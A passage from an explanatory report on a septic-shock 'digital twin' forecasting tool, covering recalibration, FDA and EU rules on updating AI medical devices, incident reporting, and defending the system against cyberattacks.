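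Recalibration can be a small change. *Learning from drops* describes a range of updates, from shifting all the risks up or down, to adjusting how far they spread, to re-estimating the whole model. The larger updates need more data. Finding the cause of the miscalibration has to come first, because if a batch of new sensors reads 4 mmHg high, recalibration would fit the forecasts to the faulty readings.

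Regular retraining has had modest benefits in other prediction software. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated different schedules on past records, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. Retraining the septic shock twin every week would leave no time for a silent run of each new version.

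If the hospital withdraws the twin permanently, it has to remove any protocol that refers to the forecast, restore the old routine of checks and keep the logs for as long as patients could sue. Withdrawal is itself a risk if a trial has shown that the twin has a benefit, so going back to an earlier version may be safer than having no twin.

### Rules on updates

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, so that changes within the plan need no further application. Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance on such plans for AI, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

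For the septic shock twin, a plan could allow recalibration every six months on hold-out patients. The new version would have to predict the number of drops to within 10%, including in patients over 65, or everyone would return to the old version. The FDA expects such changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for the forecast could not add treatment comparisons.

In the EU, the notified body that certified a class III device must approve changes that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices in August 2028, a "substantial modification" will also require a new assessment. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the first assessment covered will not count as substantial, even for a system that keeps learning after sale.

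Both approaches assume that a manufacturer makes a new version, tests it and then releases it. Revising a patient's estimated blood volume every 15 minutes under a fixed rule fits this assumption, because the approved product works that way. The approaches are harder to apply when the twin also learns how strongly the patient responds to noradrenaline. After three days, one patient's twin may predict that a small dose increase will raise blood pressure by 2 mmHg, while another patient's twin may predict 8 mmHg. The two run the same version but would give different advice on identical readings, and nobody has tested either in its current state. Nobody could have done so in advance, because the only test data for each twin come from a patient who is still being treated.

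A regulator could instead approve the twin for a range of expected responses. The manufacturer would show that the twin is safe when the expected response is between, say, 1 and 10 mmHg, and the software would withhold its advice outside those limits. If the twin applied what it learned from one patient to the next, its equations would change for everyone, and that change would need a plan or a new assessment.

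### Incidents and attacks

US hospitals must report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to within ten working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the EU, the manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents and ten to report a death. British staff can report through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. All of these reports depend on someone suspecting the device, but an incorrect prediction looks the same as a correct one. Staff should therefore be able to save the twin's inputs and display with one button whenever its advice seems odd, even if the patient was unharmed.

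A cyberattack can stop or corrupt the twin. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several large London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments. A similar attack could deprive an intensive-care unit of the laboratory results the twin relies on. An attacker who added 7 mmHg to every pressure reading would do the same harm as the misplaced sensor, in every bed at once. The twin's connection should let it read from the monitors and pumps but never send them commands. After an attack, engineers should reinstall the software from a clean copy, and nurses should check each patient's pressure with an arm cuff before anyone relies on a forecast again.
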